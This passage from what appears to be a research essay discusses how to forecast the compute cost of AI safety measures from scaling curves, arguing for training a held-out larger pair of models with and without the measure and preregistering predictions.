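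It is debatable how much of this success carries over to a safety comparison. At an exponent of 0.050, a 0.5% error in loss corresponds to about 10% of the compute, and a 2.7% error corresponds to 70%. A developer planning one large model can tolerate the smaller error and perhaps the larger one. A researcher trying to detect a penalty of 1.2 can't, unless most of the error is common to both curves and cancels. Such cancellation seems likely for a measure that changes training only slightly, and much less likely for one that changes the architecture.

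The more serious difference is that developers get less feedback on forecasts of a safety penalty than on forecasts of loss. After forecasting a large model's loss, a developer trains the model and learns whether the forecast was right. Checking a penalty forecast would also require training the model without the safety constraint. Developers usually train only the constrained model, so they can't measure the error in the penalty forecast and use it to improve the next one.

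### Testing the forecast on a larger pair

The most useful remedy is to train one larger pair of models, one with the measure and one without, and leave that pair out of the original fit. Guide Labs' test at 8 billion parameters included only the model with the measure.

The pair can be below frontier scale. Two runs at 10^24 FLOPs use 2% as much compute as one at 10^26. In the four-budget experiment, with 0.5% scatter and a raw-loss exponent of 0.050, the small runs alone give a 95% range for the penalty at 10^26 FLOPs that extends by a factor of about 16 either way. Adding the pair at 10^24 narrows this to a factor of about 1.8, if the lines are straight.

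Before adding the pair to the fit, the researcher can use it to test the shape of the curves. In the running example, a worse offset, a worse exponent and a higher floor all produced a gap of 0.037 nats at 10^20 FLOPs, but they predict different gaps at 10^24.

| What the measure changed | Predicted gap in loss at 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Offset | 0.5% |
| Exponent | 1.5% |
| Floor | 2.2% |

With independent scatter of 0.5% in each model, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.7%, which is small enough to distinguish the first case from the third but too large to distinguish the second from either. If sharing seeds and data order between the two runs gives their errors a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.2%, which is small enough to distinguish all three.

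Researchers should therefore fit several kinds of curve to the small runs and publish each curve's prediction for the large pair. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) extends this idea by replacing the single best curve with a probability distribution over possible continuations. The distribution still depends on the kinds of curve its designers considered, so it can't account for a new training method.

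They should also register the forecast before training the pair, as Canale did for the burden pilot. The registration should specify the test text, the amount of tuning for each model and the result that would count against the claim. The last item matters because a vague forecast is too easy to pass. The four-budget experiment can predict the ratio of the two losses at 10^24 FLOPs only to within about 10% either way, and almost any plausible result would fall within that range. Predicting that the ratio will stay within 1% of its small-scale value would be a much better test.

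A pair tests only the recipe used to train it, so developers need a new pair after any major change in method. This may add little work, since Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and they could run the safety comparison at the same time. If the last comparison used a third of the compute of the next model, an error of 0.004 in the exponent difference would change the penalty by only about 8%, whereas the same error would change a forecast from small models by a factor of 2.3.

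Moonshot trained two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one with hacking material and one without. This suggests that a developer will sometimes train such a pair near the frontier, at least for the later stages of training.
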